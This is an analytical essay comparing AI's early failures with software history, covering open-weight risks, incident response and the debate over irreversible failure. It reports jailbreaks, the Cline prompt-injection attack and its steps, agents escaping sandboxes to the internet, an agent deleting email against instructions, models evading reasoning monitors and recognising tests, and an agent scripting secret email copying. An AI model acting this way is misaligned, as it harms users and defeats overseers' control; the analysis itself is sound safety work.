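New faults can spread just as quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many customers had to repair theirs by hand. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o spread quickly too, but OpenAI could restore the old version itself, so users had nothing to repair.

Old hosted models can also stay in use. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but stayed available to programmers who build products on OpenAI's models. Unlike the maker of boxed software, the developer of a hosted model decides when its use ends. OpenAI publishes a shutdown date for each model it is retiring, after which the model no longer accepts ordinary requests.

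None of this applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases such a model permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often train away a model's refusals. The institute's testers hardly needed to do this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they could get past its refusal of a hacking task by asking again a few times. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital could run such a model without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier could suddenly change it.

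How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of tests into one index of capability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average gap was four months, and in late October this was still the latest overall figure on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Estimates for hacking skills are mostly longer:

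| What was measured | Models compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, Epoch AI | Best open models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall capability, Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Hacking, AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
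| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies sometimes don't release their most capable models.

Central updating should therefore shorten the period of failures for hosted models, provided the developer has an effective fix. For open models the period has no natural end, because people can keep using the faulty version. An open model with removable safeguards is also likely to match a closed model's dangerous capabilities a few months later. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released them. Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks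 before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### A new leader every seven weeks

Microsoft patched Windows XP for more than twelve years. AI models don't last nearly as long. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change, even one within the margin of error, so some leads actually lasted longer.

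Few customers switch models every seven weeks, because the leading models come from several companies. Retirement dates better reflect what users experience. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months. Another OpenAI model, o3, was available there for 16 months until OpenAI retired it in August 2026, after giving 90 days' notice. Programmers also have to switch models. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, announced that several models would shut down in July 2026, including one from March 2025 that operates a computer.

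A new version of conventional software usually keeps most of the old code, including its fixes and its bugs. A new AI model may be an old one trained further, or it may start from a new round of pre-training. In the second case, its weights contain none of the earlier corrections, and the developer carries over mostly what it kept outside the model.

Tests carry over best from one model to the next. Once OpenAI had written checks for sycophancy, it could run them on every later model. Ordinary software around a model also keeps working when the model changes, so a rule that an agent may pay only approved accounts applies whichever model proposes the payment. Training data and rewards carry over as well, and they can pass on both improvements and faults. Successive models have become harder to hijack, which suggests that developers are reusing what they learn. But a habit of mentioning goblins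 also passed from one OpenAI model to another, and Sol cheated more than the model before it.

Knowledge of a particular model is harder to keep. Someone who has learned which tasks GPT-5 always fails must learn this again for its successor. Researchers who found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o can use the same method on another model, but they can't assume they will find the same feature. Attackers lose some knowledge too, but some attacks carry over from one model to another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues devised strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests, and found that many of the strings also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they rarely worked on Claude 2.

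A substantially different model also makes much of the old evidence obsolete, so its developer has to start counting trials without failures again. This is quick when a program can score the results. But a hospital that spent six months preparing a trial of an AI model and a year running it might get its results after the model had been withdrawn. Rapid replacement should shorten the period of failures where developers can test automatically and lengthen it where evidence comes slowly.

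### Fast adoption, slow institutions

The US Census Bureau found that 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% had one by 2000. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and, by OpenAI's count, had 100 million weekly users a year later, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Early PCs often cost well over $1,000, whereas ChatGPT is free to use on devices people already own.

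Heavy use reveals common faults quickly. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in 100 million messages happens 25 times a day. But someone still has to recognise it as a failure. Users noticed exaggerated flattery within days, but a plausible mistake about a drug dose might go unreported for much longer. Fast adoption should therefore shorten the time it takes to find obvious faults, although each fault reaches more people while it lasts.

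AI is adopted much more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had collected about 50 examples of institutions predicting people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that tests miss. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning is too late to be useful.

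They also doubt that generative AI has spread faster than PCs did. A study found that 40% of American adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for PCs. But most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum essay written in reply, objects that search engines, social media and smartphones are closer parallels than the PC, and that they spread within years. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out companies' automated use of AI and probably misses the heaviest users. But it accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly, and denies only that this makes AI a normal technology. Slow adoption matters more here than whether AI is called normal, because if hospitals and courts adopt AI late, they will also discover its failures late. Late adoption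 limits the harm in the meantime but lengthens the period over which failures come to light.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where no institution slows the adoption of AI. They count regulation among the things that slow it, including the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The EU has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Individuals can also take large risks without a regulator's permission, for example by giving an agent all their passwords.

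### One model behind many products

In September 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same attack, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. The Blaster worm had spread through Windows machines around the world a month earlier. *CyberInsecurity* called for governments to require more variety in critical systems. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, and Geer soon lost his job at @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft.

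Variety also has drawbacks. A company with two operating systems has to secure both, and an intruder may need to break into only one. Windows became more secure while it was still dominant, and its dominance helped. When Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in 2004, the change protected a large share of the world's computers.

Hosted AI models share the weakness that worried Geer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, so buying from all three does not necessarily reduce a business's risk. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers lost it on all three companies' services as well as on Anthropic's own. AI is more uniform than Windows was in one respect, because every user of a hosted model usually gets the same weights. Randomised memory layouts, by contrast, made the PHP2Shell attack hard to reuse from one server to the next. Developers' instructions and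 random word choice add some variety to hosted models, but they were not designed to stop an attack from spreading.

On the other hand, no AI company has the market share that Microsoft had, and changing models is far easier than changing operating systems. The error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, which can be as simple as changing one name in a command. A company that uses AI could also keep a second developer's model ready.

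However, a second developer's model may have some of the same faults. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Such shared mistakes make it risky to have one model check another's work.

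When millions of people use the same model, its failures should last for less time but can do more harm. Somebody finds each common fault sooner, and one repair reaches every user. But an attacker who finds a fault before the developer does can use it against all of them.

### Early access to everything

Personal computers were on sale for years before most people connected them to the internet or used them for banking. AI agents get access to both almost immediately. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a request. It is most useful when it can manage its owner's inbox and calendar, run programs and send messages.

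Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Jamieson O'Reilly of Dvuln found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. A stranger who opened a badly configured page could read every credential the agent used and send messages as its owner.

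A case in January 2026 shows how such permissions help an attack spread. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort users' problem reports. An attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package, and the agent was vulnerable to this instruction. The attacker then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get the malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers, with full system access and without the owners' consent.

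Willison calls the most dangerous set of permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, but an email assistant needs all three to do its ordinary job. Granting these permissions early will probably prolong the period of serious failures, because companies will find it hard to take back access that customers rely on. Microsoft had the same difficulty with programs written to have unrestricted access to Windows.

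### Who pays for a failure

Software makers had little legal reason to prevent such failures. The licence for Windows XP limited Microsoft's liability to what the customer had paid or five dollars, whichever was greater. AI companies use similar terms. In 2024 OpenAI's terms of use capped its liability at what the customer had paid in the previous year or $100, whichever was greater.

Competition makes this worse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The experts rated competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems joint highest for expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. They judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.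 These ratings are opinions, and are weak evidence of how often harm will occur. But the mismatch between who is vulnerable and who is responsible is real, and it also existed with boxed software, where the people who could have prevented a failure seldom suffered from it.

AI developers do face legal duties that early software makers did not. These were the main ones in force in December 2026:

| Law | In force since | What it requires |
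|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers must document their models. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Makers of defective products, now including software, must compensate people they injure, even if nobody proves negligence |

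The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Both laws mainly require developers to plan for failures and report them. That should still help, since hospitals did not have to report failures when the Therac-25 accidents began.

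The Product Liability Directive gives companies a more direct reason to prevent failures. A company can't use its terms of use to escape liability, and a missing safety update can count as a defect. But the directive protects only individuals, not businesses, and only against certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. It probably wouldn't cover an agent sending a company's customer records to a stranger. These laws should shorten the period of failures somewhat, and they came much earlier in AI's history than comparable duties did in software's.

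## Whether early failures leave time to learn

Software matured because people survived its failures and could still repair it. After the Therac-25 accidents, for example, the manufacturer, AECL, added a circuit to the remaining machines to stop an excessive dose. The prediction that AI will also mature after some bad years assumes that people will still be able to fix the causes of its failures. Some researchers reject this assumption for very capable systems because they think a single failure could be too large to recover from. Others expect AI to fail early and clumsily enough to give people time to fix it.

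### A program that nobody could rehearse

A version of this dispute arose over conventional software. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, and the Pentagon later set up a panel on the computing the system would need. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on flight software for the US Navy, joined the panel in 1985 but soon resigned, giving his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

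Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. Programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to correct programs, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Missile defence would allow no such repairs, because the war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time to find and correct a mistake. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test beforehand, and designers could only guess at the enemy's decoys. Parnas concluded that the country could never trust the software, even if it happened to work.

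Another group of advisers, the Eastport Study Group, replied that much of the difficulty came from the proposed design. If the battle stations worked mostly on their own, engineers could test each one in peacetime, and one failure wouldn't disable the rest. This deals well with faults in a single station, but it doesn't help against an unknown decoy that fools every station at once. Nobody built the system, so neither side was proved right.

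### The argument from irreversible failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they predict that such a system, built with anything like current methods, would pursue aims nobody chose and kill everyone in the process. Their case against learning from failure has two premises:

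1. Some failures of a very capable system could not be undone, because the system could stop people from correcting it.
2. Tests on weaker systems don't settle how a stronger one will behave once it is able to cause such a failure.

Therefore the first serious trial must succeed.

They compare the task to three kinds of engineering, including computer security, where an attacker searches for the rare case the designers overlooked. A capable AI could search its own restrictions for such cases, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

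Another comparison is the space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't bring back for repair. They can sometimes still fix it remotely. In 2024 NASA repaired Voyager 1 from 24 billion kilometres away by moving some of its code out of a broken memory chip. But in 1982 controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a command about charging its batteries that overwrote the data it used to aim its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. A failure becomes irreversible when it destroys the means of repair, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence would deliberately destroy those means.

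Their last comparison is with nuclear reactors, where trouble can grow faster than people can react. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. Suppose each generation of neutrons lasts a ten-thousandth of a second and is 0.1% larger than the one before. After one second the reactor's power would have grown by a factor of

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

Operators can control a real reactor because about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive seconds late. These late neutrons stretch the average time between generations to about a tenth of a second, so the same reactor's power grows by only about 1% in a second. But if each generation is more than 0.65% larger than the last, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and operators no longer have time to react. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor ran out of control during a safety test, and the emergency shutdown made the surge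 worse at first.

The history of reactors also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, worked on the first attempt. Their argument shows only that the first serious trial needs to succeed. To show that it will fail, they add that developers grow AI models by training and don't understand the result, whereas Fermi's team had worked out the physics, including the delayed neutrons, before building the reactor. They are right that no comparable theory of AI exists, but this makes success on the first attempt doubtful rather than impossible.

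In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which lists AI failures since the 1950s, Roman Yampolskiy and M. S. Spellchecker distinguished recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones. They considered the failures of narrow systems about as serious as ordinary security breaches, which people recover from. But a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery, so they argued that AI safety must aim for zero failures. They added that no security system has ever achieved a perfect record.

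A little arithmetic shows why the standard is so strict. Suppose developers release 100 systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

That would be an excellent record for failures people can repair, but a terrible one if a single failure ends everything.

No AI system has yet caused a failure of that kind, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports Anthropic head Dario Amodei's warning that, without better safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. It contrasts this with the *International AI Safety Report*, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control. That assessment predates the summer's incidents, so it can't settle whether Amodei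 is right about the next generation.

### Why passing tests may not be enough

The second premise has much better support. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms' reproduction rate held steady at first but then began to rise, because they had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test.

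Korzekwa also argued that AI could cause harm before release, during training and testing. This happened in the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents involved used a model that OpenAI had never released.

In December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needs to know how models will behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". Its fixed tests cover only known risks, and capable models can recognise the tests, so OpenAI also monitors models at work and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. It found, somewhat reassuringly, that models that reasoned more about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. However, developers can't count on models behaving better outside tests.

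### The continuity argument

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to learn. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expected AI to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argued that people give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so they will find out that a system misunderstands instructions while it can do little damage.

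Narayanan and Kapoor believe the events of 2026 support this view, which they call the continuity hypothesis. In their September essay in AI as Normal Technology, they note that rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. The two want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they would put additional money into controlling agents from outside rather than into alignment. They leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave, and call that question a test of their framework.

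The two sides disagree about the first premise because they have different views of what limits the damage from a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor think people limit it by deciding how much access to give a system, and that they can make those decisions gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable enough system could take more access than anyone gave it. The Hugging Face attack supports Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, since nobody had given the agents internet access, but OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what was happening.

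They also disagree about what early failures can teach. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that weak systems will misbehave visibly, but they deny that correcting these systems prepares anyone for a system that could defeat the correction. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee gradual consequences. Even if engineers increase a reactor's output in tiny steps, its behaviour changes abruptly once each generation of neutrons is more than 0.65% larger than the last.

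Future observations could favour one side or the other:

| Question | Evidence for irreversible failure | Evidence for continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Can people always recover? | Agents keep running after their developer finds them and tries to stop them | More capable agents still escape at times, but developers stop them sooner and with less damage |
| Do weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave? | A new model misbehaves seriously in ordinary use after its predecessors and its own tests gave no sign of it | Researchers predict a new model's misbehaviour from older models, and its record in use matches |
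| Do institutions respond in time? | Similar incidents recur and grow despite earlier warnings | Incidents become rarer as models improve, and outside inspectors confirm it |

A run of recoverable failures can't show that the next one will be recoverable, especially if the next model is more capable. An unrecoverable failure would prove Yudkowsky and Soares right, but too late for anyone to act on it. People therefore have to judge by weaker evidence, such as how quickly developers notice an escape.

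One recent sign counts against the continuity argument, which relies on agents being poor at hiding. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in 2026. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. The two models performed about equally on most other alignment tests. Zvi infers that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become easier to recognise as models improve. That is plausible, but equal scores could also mean that the models behave about the same, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

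### The Morris worm

Whether institutions respond in time is partly a historical question, and the internet's first major emergency is the obvious case to check. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, apparently to find out how large the network was.

The worm got into machines through a debugging option in a common mail program that let strangers run commands, and through a memory-safety fault in a program that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and used connections between computers configured to trust each other.

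Each new copy of Morris's worm was supposed to check whether the machine already had one. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by faking a "yes", so he made the new copy stay one time in seven whatever the answer. He hadn't realised how often copies would return to the same machine, and they piled up until infected computers were too busy to do anything else. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

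Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the worm apart overnight, and Berkeley was sending out fixes by the next morning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) stresses that this response was informal, as the people who saved the network mostly happened to know one another's phone numbers. Five days later, government and university experts met to review the incident and agreed that somebody had to be in charge. The Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. It announced the team five weeks after the worm, with four part-time staff, some with no background in security.

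CERT helped people respond to attacks, but attacks continued. According to the same essay, the historians Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke found that the main obstacle between 1989 and 2005 was trust, because strangers in different companies and countries had to share sensitive information. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, large parts of the world still had no response team. Code Red spread in 2001 through the same general kind of memory fault that Morris had exploited 13 years earlier.

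CERT's figures suggest that the early warning changed little. People reported 132 incidents to CERT in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003, the last year for which it published a count. The number of computers on the internet rose from about 130,000 to 172 million, so there was roughly one report per thousand computers in both years. These counts are crude, because CERT could record an attack on thousands of sites as one incident, but they give no sign that the average computer was safer after 14 years of coordinated response.

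### Calling the 2026 attack a normal accident

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the attack on Hugging Face the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. This is plainly wrong in terms of damage, since WannaCry alone infected far more computers. The comparison is more reasonable as a warning. Neither Morris nor OpenAI meant to attack anyone, and in both cases investigators could find out who was responsible and study how it happened, help they would not get from a hostile government or a criminal gang.

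The Foundation for American Innovation essay, which reports Joyce's remark, calls the attack a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced this term in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that some complex systems will have accidents however well people run them, and that society might have to redesign or abandon such systems. The essay argues that society can also choose to accept the accidents and learn from them, and even welcomes incidents like this one. That is sensible advice for accidents people can recover from, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who deny that people will be able to recover from every accident.

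In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, Azhar (2026) also begins with the Morris worm but considers today's agents worse, because they can draw on nearly everything people have written about networks and can sustain a long attack. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a worm that runs on publicly available AI models and changes its strategy as it spreads. Patching one vulnerability would not stop such a worm, because it could look for another.

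### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI writes that it immediately stopped running its leading models on some kinds of research, and that raising its security standards brought "great cost and delays". On 18 August it said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that its largest planned training runs were still on hold, and that the agents had also broken into four services the company didn't name. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting its main safety policy. After break-ins by its own models, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

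On 17 September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first reports under a new OpenAI disclosure policy.

In another incident three days later, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown vulnerabilities that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

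At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is unusually good evidence that the company had changed, because delaying a product costs money and there had been no public disaster with that model to force the decision.

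Governments mostly asked for voluntary steps. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. In October, three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) set out ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices include preserving evidence, strengthening containment before restarting agents, and notifying the government. The attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that future incidents may not be.

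By November OpenAI had said its leading models would train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. It had also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order and doesn't depend on the research project's own software. It promised to keep requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model will behave as intended, although this slows releases. Four outside organisations now have access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had meanwhile sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

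### Faster than in 1988, but not everywhere

| | After the Morris worm | After the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Responders identified the source or cause | Within a day | 9 days after the attack began |
| First new institution or agreement | 5 weeks (CERT) | 11 weeks (White House Accord) |
| Published guidance on handling incidents | Nearly 3 years, in a general security handbook | 3 months, for AI developers |
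| Response teams across the world | About 15 years | No equivalent yet |

OpenAI has learned quickly by the standards of software. Microsoft put security ahead of features only after years of worms, whereas OpenAI twice interrupted its most valuable work and rebuilt its research systems in about four months. This was much easier because developers control hosted models centrally. The result of Narayanan and Kapoor's test therefore partly supports them, since the outcry did change what at least one company does.

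There is less evidence that the changes have prevented similar failures. OpenAI's repairs after July didn't stop another agent from reaching the internet ten weeks later, although the company noticed sooner and the agent did far less. In October METR and Redwood Research described further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its main safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

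Fixes may also have created new faults. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection. Nobody was harmed, but if that is right, a fix for one fault introduced another in what the agent was trying to do. Isolation and a fast off switch limit the damage from such behaviour but don't remove the behaviour itself.

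The slowest part so far has been telling the people affected. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but some learned of it very late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip. The author helps run a security company and has an interest in alarming possible customers, but these delays give fair reason to doubt that outsiders could respond in time to a more serious incident. He also notes that the new American guidance is written for AI developers, although the organisations the agents broke into mostly do other work.

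Matias and Zhang call for independent reporting of incidents with open models and agents, which the largest developers' disclosures don't cover. No company can pause a worm that runs on models anyone can download, so the response would depend on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

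## How long a period of failures to expect

The comparison's fourth premise is that AI will improve in about the time software took. This forecast rests on a single analogy, and such forecasts often go wrong. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the record of Milford Haven, a British port they considered the most similar site. Two analysts pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

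### A better way to use analogies

Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) uses this example to show how people stop searching once they find a case that supports their forecast. Under their method, published in its final form in 2007, experts must look for more cases before anyone makes a prediction.

Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each one resembles the present situation and how it differs, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and records how the case ended. Someone else then follows a fixed rule and predicts the outcome of the highest-rated case. For example, one expert considered a hostile bid for a telephone company and rated a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The bank takeover had succeeded at about the first price offered, so the forecast for the telephone company was the same.

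Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised most of the conflicts and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using no method | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 38% |
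| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts contradicted their own analogies in 22 forecasts. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas the fixed rule would have got 45% of them right.

These results are encouraging but not strong. Eight conflicts are a small sample, the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and experts who recalled more cases may simply have known more. The experts were predicting decisions, whereas a timetable for AI is a prediction of how long something will take.

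There is less evidence on durations, but it supports the same conclusion. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them how similar projects had gone, and he recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished its curriculum after eight years.

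### Four past cases

A rough guide for AI is how many years earlier technologies took, after they arrived, to show a clear decline in serious failures. The ratings below of each case's similarity to AI are rough judgements. A case scores higher if it involved trained models or hostile text from strangers, and lower if its makers worked from a well-understood theory or couldn't change what they had already sold.

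| Past case | Years to a clear decline in failures | Similarity to AI | Direction in which it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications (security) | More than 12, perhaps 25, from the first description of SQL injection | 6 | Too short, because programmers already had a structural fix |
| Self-driving cars (reliability) | 11 from the start of Google's project to a public service, 25 from the first long demonstration | 6 | Too long for jobs where mistakes are cheap |
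| Desktop operating systems (security) | 9 to 12 from Windows 95, nearly 30 from the first mass-market PCs | 4 | Too short, because a secure design was already on sale |
| Commercial aviation (reliability) | About 17 from the first jet airliner, 55 from the first scheduled passenger flights | 3 | Too short, because investigators could usually find the cause of a crash |

American airlines had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 2 ten years later. Improvement that fast requires finding out why failures happen. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators found the cause by repeatedly pressurising another Comet's cabin in a tank of water until the metal cracked, and manufacturers designed later jets accordingly. AI developers rarely get such a clear answer about why a model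 failed, so AI could take longer than ten years to improve as much. It could also take less time, because a developer can replace a hosted model in a day, whereas airlines fly the same aircraft for decades.

The result depends heavily on the starting date, as the two desktop figures show. For AI, the count could start with ChatGPT in 2022 or with the first widely sold agents in 2025.

All four technologies also eventually improved, so the table is biased in the same way as a list of completed curricula. Memory-safety faults took about 50 years to decline clearly even in Android, and internet routing is still insecure. A fair forecast has to allow for the possibility that AI will be just as slow to improve.

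Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the comparison to use is web applications for security and self-driving cars for reliability. The rule yields no comparison for alignment, because none of these technologies failed by competently pursuing a goal its makers didn't want.

### When real attacks on agents began

Existing forecasts about AI offer another check. In 2025 Steve Newman predicted in Second Thoughts that attackers would turn to agents sooner than they had turned to personal computers.

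He was right. The attack on the coding assistant Cline began on 28 January 2026, less than six months after his essay and about a year after companies started selling agents widely. The hijacked agent, which sorted problem reports, couldn't access the passwords for publishing Cline, but as Willison (2026) explains, it shared a store of temporary files with the system that could. By filling the store with junk, an attacker could push out the genuine files and replace them with ones that stole the passwords. A researcher had reported the weakness, but Cline didn't act quickly enough.

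The poisoned release could have stolen files or wiped disks on thousands of computers, but it only installed another agent, as Krebs on Security reported.

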